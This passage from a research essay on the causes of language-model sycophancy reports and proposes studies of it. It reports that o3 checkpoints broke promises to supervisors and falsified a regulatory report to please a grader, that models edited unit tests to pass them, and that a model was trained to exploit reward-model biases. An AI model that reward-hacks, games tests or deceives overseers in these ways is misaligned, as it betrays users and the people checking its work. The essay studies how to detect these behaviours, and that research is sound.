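OpenAI's summary of the research calls prompt-based experiments "bound to fail" as a reliable measurement. GPT-5.5's reversal is good evidence that they are fragile. The missing trend in o3 is weaker evidence, because the main reasons to expect a trend are the researchers' hypothesis and the results of their document method. The late checkpoint was also generally worse at following instructions, which would shrink its gaps in a prompt-based test regardless of its goal.

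### Promises and coding style in o3

The researchers applied the document method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run in the o3 line. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

In one task, the model needs a restricted tool to finish some code. To get the necessary rights, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. In the documents for one copy of each checkpoint, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the documents for the other copy, these preferences are reversed. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

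| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. A second task, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a regulatory report, also produced a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before the fine-tuning as it did when it believed that the grader rewards finishing. Its behavior changed much more when it believed that the grader rewards honesty. A reward-seeking sycophant might similarly change little if it learned that graders reward agreement, but correct users much more often if it learned that graders reward correction.

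For coding style, the researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint 36 times, once for each combination of three style features, six pairs of parties and two directions of preference. They averaged the results over 14 coding evaluations. The gap in the grader's favor grew between the early and late checkpoints against all three other parties, with a posterior probability that rounds to 100% in each case. For the control pairs, the probabilities of growth were 62%, 84% and 98%. The 98% figure, for users against EU law, suggests that responsiveness to other parties also changed, but by much less. In coding tasks built around an ethical dilemma, however, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank.

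An alternative explanation is that the late checkpoint was more likely to recall the documents while working. On ten of the evaluations, among the replies with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned the documents' claims rose from about 1% to 11%. The average gap still grew when the researchers kept only replies that recalled the preferences correctly, but this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's replies on any of those ten tasks. The replies it kept may also not be typical, because a model may be most likely to mention its grader when it is already inclined to please it.

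The trend is good evidence that this run increased reward-seeking in coding, but it is only one run, and its relevance to conversation is uncertain. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat and reason about graders only in tasks that resemble those in its reinforcement learning.

### Testing the method on models with known aims

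To check that the method would not identify the grader in every model, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. In the version trained to please the grader, swapping the preferences of the grader and users shifted the use of list comprehensions by 81 percentage points toward the grader's preference.

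The method worked less well with the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three other sets of tasks. The researchers blame that version's training, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader and the training moved the gap toward users on every set of tasks. This is plausible, but the version trained to please users is also the closest of the three to a sycophantic model. A sycophancy experiment should therefore give more weight to how the gap changes between models than to the sign of a single gap.

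Two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, provided a more independent check. Redwood had trained them on coding tasks that rewarded passing unit tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. For list comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favor was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the version that cheated. In Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. Redwood also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had become the more reward-seeking of the two. A narrow habit of editing tests would not explain why these models followed the grader's preference about list comprehensions, which was unrelated to the cheating.

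### A model trained to please reward models

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built a model that does whatever it believes reward models rate highly. They call this reward-model sycophancy, although it need not involve agreeing with users.

The researchers first trained a Claude model on synthetic documents describing 52 fictional biases. According to the documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is out of place, and lower scores to replies that recommend seeing a doctor. They then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train the model to exploit 47 of the biases. They held out the other five and removed fine-tuning examples in which those could have applied.

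The trained model exploited the five held-out biases much more often than before. It also exploited new biases described in a prompt. In one example, one of several news articles in the prompt reported that reward models give higher scores to answers with code blocks. When asked about a different article, on solar panels, the model put part of its answer in an unnecessary code block. Learning only the rewarded behaviors would not explain this.

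The documents alone had little effect. Although they described what reward models supposedly liked, the model exploited the 47 biases about as often as the ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku did until it was trained on them. This is weak evidence that the model was not already seeking reward models' approval in ordinary chat, but it may instead have failed to connect the documents with the task.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. It replaced the reinforcement learning with DPO, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse replies, and the model again exploited held-out biases. Supervised fine-tuning on high-scoring replies alone generalized less well. How a model learns from rewards may therefore affect whether it acquires a general aim or a list of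 habits.

Both teams set out to produce a model that pleases reward models, so their results are not evidence that ordinary RLHF produces one. The results do show what such a model would look like and how to detect it.

### The missing sycophancy test

No published study appears to have changed a model's beliefs about its grader and then measured how often it agrees with mistaken users. Existing tests of changing these beliefs concern coding style, honesty and quirks such as chocolate in recipes. The closest experiment on sycophancy is in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues. They trained some models on documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and others on documents that said it never does this. After brief reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of answers, they asked the models political questions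 in prompts where the user had stated their views. Models trained on the first set of documents gave sycophantic answers more often, and models trained on the second set gave them less often.

These documents described Claude's own behavior, so the models may have been imitating that behavior. Some documents in the second set also contained the claim that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward, which mixes a belief about the model with a belief about its grader. More realistic training afterward weakened the effects on sycophancy and in one case left no significant effect.

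A direct test would take checkpoints from before and after RLHF and fine-tune two copies of each on different documents. One copy's documents would say that graders reward agreement with users' mistaken beliefs, while the developer wants the mistakes corrected. The other copy's documents would say that graders reward correction, while the developer wants users to feel supported. Further pairs of copies would get documents in which graders' preferences conflict with users', or users' preferences conflict with the developer's.

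Each copy would then talk to users who are mistaken and users who are right, with no mention of grading. Existing benchmarks could supply many of the prompts. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which studies where in training sycophancy emerges, uses a benchmark that measures how often a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects. It also uses tests for agreement with users' opinions and for flattery in social and moral dilemmas.

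Suppose one copy of a policy is fine-tuned to believe that graders reward agreement, and another to believe that they reward correction. The first agrees with 55% of mistaken users and the second with 20%. With 300 prompts for each copy, the 35-point gap has a standard error of about 4 points. Fine-tuning adds its own variation, so an experimenter should train several copies for each set of beliefs. When Højmark and colleagues repeated one fine-tuning five times with overlapping sets of documents, the final rates spanned 4 points.

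The table assumes that the experimenter also taught every copy of the model a harmless fact about the grader, such as that it prefers double quotation marks in code. The experimenter does this to check whether the model acts on its beliefs about graders at all.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Agreement follows the grader's supposed preference, and the gap grows during RLHF | RLHF made the sycophancy at least partly reward-seeking |
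| The same gap exists before RLHF | The reward-seeking came from an earlier stage of training |
| Agreement follows users' supposed preference when it conflicts with the grader's | The model aims to please users more than graders |
| Every pair of parties produces a similar gap | The model acts on whatever the documents say people want |
| Agreement does not change, but the model adopts the grader's quotation marks | Agreement is mainly a habit |
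| Neither agreement nor quotation marks change | The beliefs may not have taken hold, or the model does not seek reward in these tasks |

The belief test cannot show where a habit of agreeing came from. A policy may also combine habit with reward-seeking. In the example, the policy still agrees with 20% of mistaken users when it believes that graders reward correction. This could be habit, or the policy may hold that belief only weakly.

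### What can mislead

The documents may affect behavior just by bringing a subject to mind. In the promise experiment, both copies of the early checkpoint broke their promise much less often than the checkpoint had before fine-tuning, even though one copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty and promise-keeping more salient. Documents about mistaken users could similarly make every copy more careful about the facts. Comparing the copies removes an effect that is equal in both, but if agreement falls close to zero in both, the comparison will have no gap left to measure.

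Dividing the claims by subject would reduce this problem. One copy could learn that graders reward correction in chemistry and agreement in history, and the other could learn the reverse. The training text for both copies would mention correcting people equally often. A reward-seeking policy would correct more chemistry mistakes in the first copy and more history mistakes in the second, whereas general caution would affect both subjects in both copies.

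Leaving the grader out of the prompt does not stop a model from recognizing a test. A user who insists that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon may look like part of a benchmark. If the model has learned that sycophancy benchmarks reward correction, it may correct the user whatever the documents said about graders, and the experiment will miss its reward-seeking. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models to be sycophantic made them more aware of evaluation, so the models that most need testing may be the most difficult to test. Prompts based on real conversations would help keep the model from recognizing the test.

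A model might also realize that the documents are fake. Højmark and colleagues scanned the reasoning in about 80,000 replies and found only one case in which a model considered this possibility. The scan could not detect doubts that the models did not write down.

Even a model that accepts the documents may not use them. Højmark and colleagues found that models could answer direct questions about graders' preferences correctly and still fail to recall those preferences during a task. A low score on the direct questions can also reflect whom a model was trained to please, as well as what it has learned. The model trained to please OpenAI's leadership always recalled the EU law's preference after training on the EU documents alone, but only 27% of the time after learning both sides of a conflict. In some of its wrong answers, it stated both preferences correctly and then gave the leadership's,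 reasoning that this would please them.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) gives a further reason for caution, concluding that synthetic documents can create new associations predictably but do not easily override existing ones. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model endorsed this view when answering questions and in debates. But when reinforcement learning taught it to exploit faulty coding tests, it became more broadly misaligned than models that had learned the same exploits without the documents. Stating in the training prompt that reward hacking was acceptable did prevent the broader misalignment.

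Their experiment does not contradict the o3 results, because it measured how beliefs shape later training, while Højmark and colleagues measured behavior immediately after the documents. But it does suggest that sycophancy will be harder to test than coding style. A grader's preference for double quotation marks is new information to a model, but many models have probably been trained on text saying that human raters favor agreement. Documents claiming that graders reward correction would have to overcome that training, and the belief they try to instill is the one that should change a reward-seeking sycophant's behavior most. It might be easier to instill the belief that a new grader checks replies against an answer key, because that would not contradict what the model has learned about human raters.

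## Combining the manipulations in one experiment

The belief test can show that a policy aims at approval, but not which flaw in its raters led them to reward agreement. The other manipulations are also ambiguous, since each can give the same result under at least two explanations. An experimenter who combines them can use one manipulation to distinguish between explanations that fit the result of another.

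### Two pairs of explanations that one test confuses

Heavy-tailed noise and extremal failure can both make quality rise and then fall as optimization gets stronger, and neither the depth nor the speed of the fall distinguishes them. With heavy-tailed errors, quality returns to its starting level in Kwa and colleagues' proof but ends much lower in Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, where large errors accompany low quality. In that example, quality also falls faster when the errors have lighter tails.

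Using several reward models separates the two explanations. A rater who only picks the better of two replies cannot make an enormous error, so a heavy tail must come from the reward model, which turns those choices into scores with no upper limit. An experimenter can train five reward models on labels from different raters and reward the policy with the median of their scores, since one huge score can dominate a mean. If each model wildly overrates 1% of replies, independently of the others, the median is far too high for only about one reply in 100,000. The decline should then disappear or come much later. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the general point that different ways of combining evaluators expose different errors.

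If the failure is extremal, all five reward models have learned from the same narrow range of replies and will probably extrapolate in the same direction, so the median fails too. Labels on the policy's new replies should fix this failure.

Swapping evaluators can fail to distinguish a bias that all raters share from targeting of particular raters' weaknesses. One policy may have learned that all raters like agreement, and another may have learned which raters cannot check which subjects. Both policies score well with their raters and badly against an answer key, and fresh labels from the same raters don't help with either. Shuffling the rater cues separates the two, because only the second policy relies on information about who is rating.

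### A crossed design

The design extends the earlier example of raters with different answer keys. Users make mistakes in chemistry, arithmetic and history, but half of the users in the training prompts are right. Half of the ordinary raters have the chemistry key, half have the arithmetic key, and none has the history key. Informed raters have all three. An arbitrary color in each prompt indicates the rater's group.

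| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Raters | One ordinary rater per pair; five ordinary raters from the same group, with five reward models; one informed rater |
| Extra labels | On the starting model's replies; on the optimized policy's replies |
| Rater cue | Correct; shuffled |
| Optimization strength | Several checkpoints from every run |

The first three factors give 12 arms. Strength adds no arms, because each run passes through every level of it. A thirteenth arm rewards the policy directly from the answer keys and controls for changes that any training would cause.

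Both settings for extra labels use the same number of labels, so any difference comes from which replies they cover. Dandapanthula and colleagues show how much that choice can matter. They trained a model to write clinical notes against an automated judge that rewarded complete documentation, including vital signs, and some notes contained vital signs that nobody had mentioned. Revising the judge's instructions after reviewing eight of the original model's notes still left three or more invented vital signs in 19.8% of the trained model's notes. When the eight notes came mostly from the region that optimization favors, the figure was 1.0%. A more capable model stood in for the physicians in this experiment.

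After training, the experimenter has the original raters and new raters judge each policy's replies, and also checks the replies against the answer keys. The belief test can build on the cues by giving one copy of a policy synthetic documents stating that "red" raters now have the chemistry key, and another copy documents stating that they still lack it. If the policy models its raters, the first copy should correct more chemistry mistakes than the second. If it has only learned to agree about chemistry when it sees "red", both copies should behave the same.

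No published study appears to have crossed these factors for sycophancy. Training enough policies to do so is realistic for small models, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained 40 policies with different rubrics, plus a neutral one.

### The joint patterns

The crossed design also shows whether the effect of one change depends on another.

| Mechanism | Pattern across the arms | Finished policy |
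|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | Five raters help, and help more at later checkpoints if the noise has heavy tails | New evaluators lower the scores of agreeing and correcting replies alike |
| Extremal | Labels on the policy's replies help only at later checkpoints | The original raters dislike the replies that the reward model scores highest |
| Shared bias | Sycophancy rises from the first checkpoints in every arm except the control | Raters approve, even in subjects they can check |
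| Blind spot common to the pool | Informed raters remove the rise in history; shuffling the cues does not | Agreement about history is the same for both groups |
| Targeting | Informed raters or shuffled cues remove the rise in chemistry and arithmetic, and using both removes no more than either | Agreement follows the cue, and the documents change it only if the policy models its raters |

Mixtures of effects should combine these patterns. With shared bias and extremal failure, sycophancy would rise from the start and then accelerate, and fresh labels would remove only the acceleration. With shared bias and targeting, shuffling the cues would lower sycophancy but leave it above the control. A mixture can also produce a new pattern. For example, if raters skim long replies, fresh labels from informed raters may help while fresh labels from ordinary raters do nothing.

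### A rule for reading the results

Before training, the experimenter should choose the smallest difference that matters, for example five percentage points. The experimenter then compares the starting model with the policy trained with one ordinary rater and correct cues, to check whether sycophancy has risen. If it has not, the experiment has no increase to explain.

If it has risen, a mechanism counts as present when its intervention lowers sycophancy by a statistically reliable amount and the matching pattern in the table also appears. It counts as negligible when the whole confidence interval lies below five points. Any other result is undecided, which is likely for several mechanisms in a first experiment.

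Suppose sycophancy rises from 30% to 50%. Shuffling the cues lowers it to 42%, informed raters lower it to 37% whether or not the cues are shuffled, and the control is at 28%. Targeting then accounts for about 8 points and blind spots common to the rater pool for another 5. The remaining 9 points above the control suggest a shared bias if they appear early in training and neither fresh labels nor extra raters remove them.

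### How many replies

For two arms with sycophancy rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent replies needed in each is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For a rise from 30% to 35%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4375 / 0.0025, or about 1,400 replies per arm. Detecting a rise to 40% would take about 350.

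Replies to the same prompt are not independent. If the experimenter samples ten replies per prompt and their correlation is 0.3, each arm needs about 5,200 replies, from 520 prompts, to provide as much information as 1,400 independent replies.

### Why training runs are the real sample

These numbers describe how precisely an experimenter can measure two particular policies. But the question is whether a training method makes policies more sycophantic, and each training run provides only one example of what the method produces.

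After weeks of comparing training recipes for models that reason in Greek, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found that changing only the random seed shifted accuracy by more than any data or recipe effect they had been trying to interpret. Three runs of one configuration with different seeds scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a range of 7.7 points.

The standard deviation across those runs was 4.4 points. If sycophancy varied as much between runs, a comparison of two single runs with 1,400 replies each would have a standard error of about 6.5 points. Even unlimited replies would reduce it only to 6.2 points. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 13 runs per arm.

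Sycophancy may vary less than this. Some of the 4-point spread across Højmark and colleagues' repeated runs was sampling error, because each run had only 200–245 usable replies. The variation also depends on the training algorithm. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated its training with three seeds and found that DPO generally made political agreement scores less sensitive to the seed. A pilot with four or five runs of one arm would give a rough estimate of the variation before the experimenter runs the rest.

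Each repetition needs a new sample of labels, a new reward model and a new policy. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models independently on the same data, and the models disagreed substantially even about how much better the preferred reply was. If every policy in an arm shared one reward model, the effects of that model's quirks would look like effects of the arm.

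Crossing the factors reduces the number of runs needed, because every run contributes to several comparisons. With four runs in each of the 12 arms, the comparison of correct and shuffled cues has 24 runs on each side. If the standard deviation is the same as in the Greek study, this comparison could detect a difference of about 3.7 points. Interactions are harder to detect, since the effect of shuffling the cues would have to be about 9 points larger with one ordinary rater than with an informed one. The targeting contrast within a single policy should be more precise, because differences in how agreeable the runs are overall largely cancel out.

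### What to run first

The part of the design that takes the fewest resources needs no policy training. The experimenter draws 64 replies to each prompt from the starting model, trains reward models on labels from ordinary and informed raters, and scores the same replies with every reward model. Best-of-N then covers rater quality, optimization strength and cues, because a reward model that has the cue in its input can learn to score replies differently for each group. This stage cannot test beliefs, and it is a weak test of extremal failure because it only selects replies that the starting model already produces.

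If sycophancy rises under best-of-N sampling, four trained arms are worth running next: ordinary raters with correct cues, ordinary raters with shuffled cues, informed raters with correct cues, and the control. Four runs of each arm would produce 16 policies. These runs could reveal large effects of targeting and blind spots, and would show whether enough sycophancy remains to justify the other arms. If sycophancy doesn't rise under best-of-N, a few runs of the first arm are still worth doing, because reinforcement learning can reach replies that sampling misses.

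### Sycophancy before preference training

All of this assumes that preference training causes much of the sycophancy. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. Yao and colleagues describe a later test of OpenAI's base models that found little or no such agreement.

In newer measurements, too, much of the sycophancy appears before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* tested three open model families on three benchmarks after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Detecting a rise of that size from a 30% baseline would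 take about 1,900 independent replies per arm.

These results don't clear human preferences entirely. Other models wrote many of the example conversations, and those models had been through preference training themselves.

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages of open models, where a lineage is a training path that ends in a released model. They wrote a moral verdict into the model's side of a conversation, had the user disagree, and measured how much more often the model abandoned the verdict after the disagreement than after a neutral message. In OLMo-3 7B, this effect rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 training steps, when instruction data entered the mix. Later training raised the average in some lineages and lowered it in others.

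A model's own later training mostly determined which questions it gave in on. For Tülu-3 8B, using the checkpoint after preference training to predict those questions removed 85% of the remaining error. Using a model trained from the same base by another route removed only 19%. Preference training can therefore change which users a model fails without changing the average much.

Every arm should start from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, and the experimenter should record the change in sycophancy on each prompt as well as the overall rate. This design can explain the sycophancy that preference training adds or shifts between prompts, but not the sycophancy already present in the checkpoint.

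### Simulated raters

Human labels for 12 arms and several repetitions would be expensive, so most laboratories would use language models as raters, which may lack the human weaknesses that matter to the experiment. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that people's ratings of language models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance. An experimenter would have to build such expectations into a simulated rater. In the same study, an automated judge's scores for participants' work had an average correlation of only 0.30 with the consensus of three human raters.

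Results can also depend on which model simulates the person. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested a customer-service agent with simulated shoppers. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with one model as the shopper and 75.9% with another. The simulated shoppers were more polite than real ones and asked more questions. They were also a poorer guide to the agent's success with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English.

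Simulated raters are still useful for checking the method, because an experimenter can plant one mechanism at a time and see whether the decision rule identifies it. But a planted weakness may have no effect. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave automated judges biases, and policies learned to exploit a bias toward self-praise on both datasets tested but never exploited a bias toward a certain tone on one of them. When a policy does not exploit its raters' planted weakness, the experimenter should have the reward model score prepared exploits. If these earn high rewards, the incentive existed but the policy did not find it.

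How much each mechanism contributes with real people is a question for human raters. They could label the four arms of the smaller experiment.

### The agreement detector

Any method of counting sycophantic replies is itself a proxy. Shapira and colleagues point out that users often only imply their views and that a reply can endorse a view through selective framing, so it is hard to tell a neutral reply from one that softly agrees. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader, one of the better-tested detectors, matched experts' judgments on 92.9% of 99 held-out examples.

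Detector errors shrink the measured effect even when they are spread evenly. If a detector is right 92% of the time about both sycophantic and other replies, a rise from 30% to 35% looks like a rise from 33.2% to 37.4%, and the number of replies needed to detect it grows from about 1,400 to 2,000. Uneven errors are worse, because an arm that learns to agree by leaving out objections will look like a success if the detector misses this.

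Checking the detector against human labels will not expose mistakes that people also make. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test for automated judges, calls this a limitation of every test that uses human labels as its reference, because a model that repeats people's errors will match their labels. Using questions with known answers avoids part of the problem. The experimenter should also use a second detector from another model family and keep both detectors out of the training reward. People with the answer keys should grade a random sample of responses from every arm, without knowing which arm each response came from.

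Deployed assistants often have a profile of the user in the prompt. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, such profiles raised inappropriate agreement by more than the five points this design is meant to detect. An experiment without profiles could therefore rank the mechanisms correctly but underestimate how sycophantic the assistant will be in deployment. Testing the finished policies with and without profiles would show whether the ranking holds.

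### If the mechanisms cannot be separated

A sceptic could object that real cases mix these mechanisms so thoroughly that the categories mean little. For example, a tired rater who likes agreement, knows no chemistry and skims long replies contributes to nearly all of them at once.

The design can estimate how much sycophancy each intervention removes, even when more than one Goodhart effect is present. A developer deciding whether to pay for expert raters or fresh labels needs those estimates more than a classification of the failure. If expert raters remove 13 points and fresh labels remove 2, the developer should hire the experts.

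These amounts do not always add up. In the earlier example with β at 2, a one-point bonus for agreement raised sycophancy from 20% to 65%. A second one-point bonus from another cause would raise it to 93%. Removing either cause first lowers sycophancy by 28 points, and removing the other then lowers it by 45, so each cause appears to matter less when the experimenter removes it first. Averaging over both orders is a reasonable convention rather than a fact about the policy, and it gives each cause about 37 points.

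Some failures occur only when two causes are present. If raters misjudge only very long replies, and only strong optimization produces such replies, then either better raters or gentler optimization would remove the entire problem. Any division of the failure between the two causes would therefore be arbitrary. The crossed design can show that each cause's effect depends on the other, but it cannot assign each cause a separate share of the failure.

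Each intervention can also affect more than one mechanism. An answer key may make raters more careful about everything, and fresh labels can reduce chance errors in the reward model as well as extend its range. The estimates come from one starting model, one pool of raters and one range of optimization strength, so a developer with different raters could find the same mechanisms in quite different proportions.
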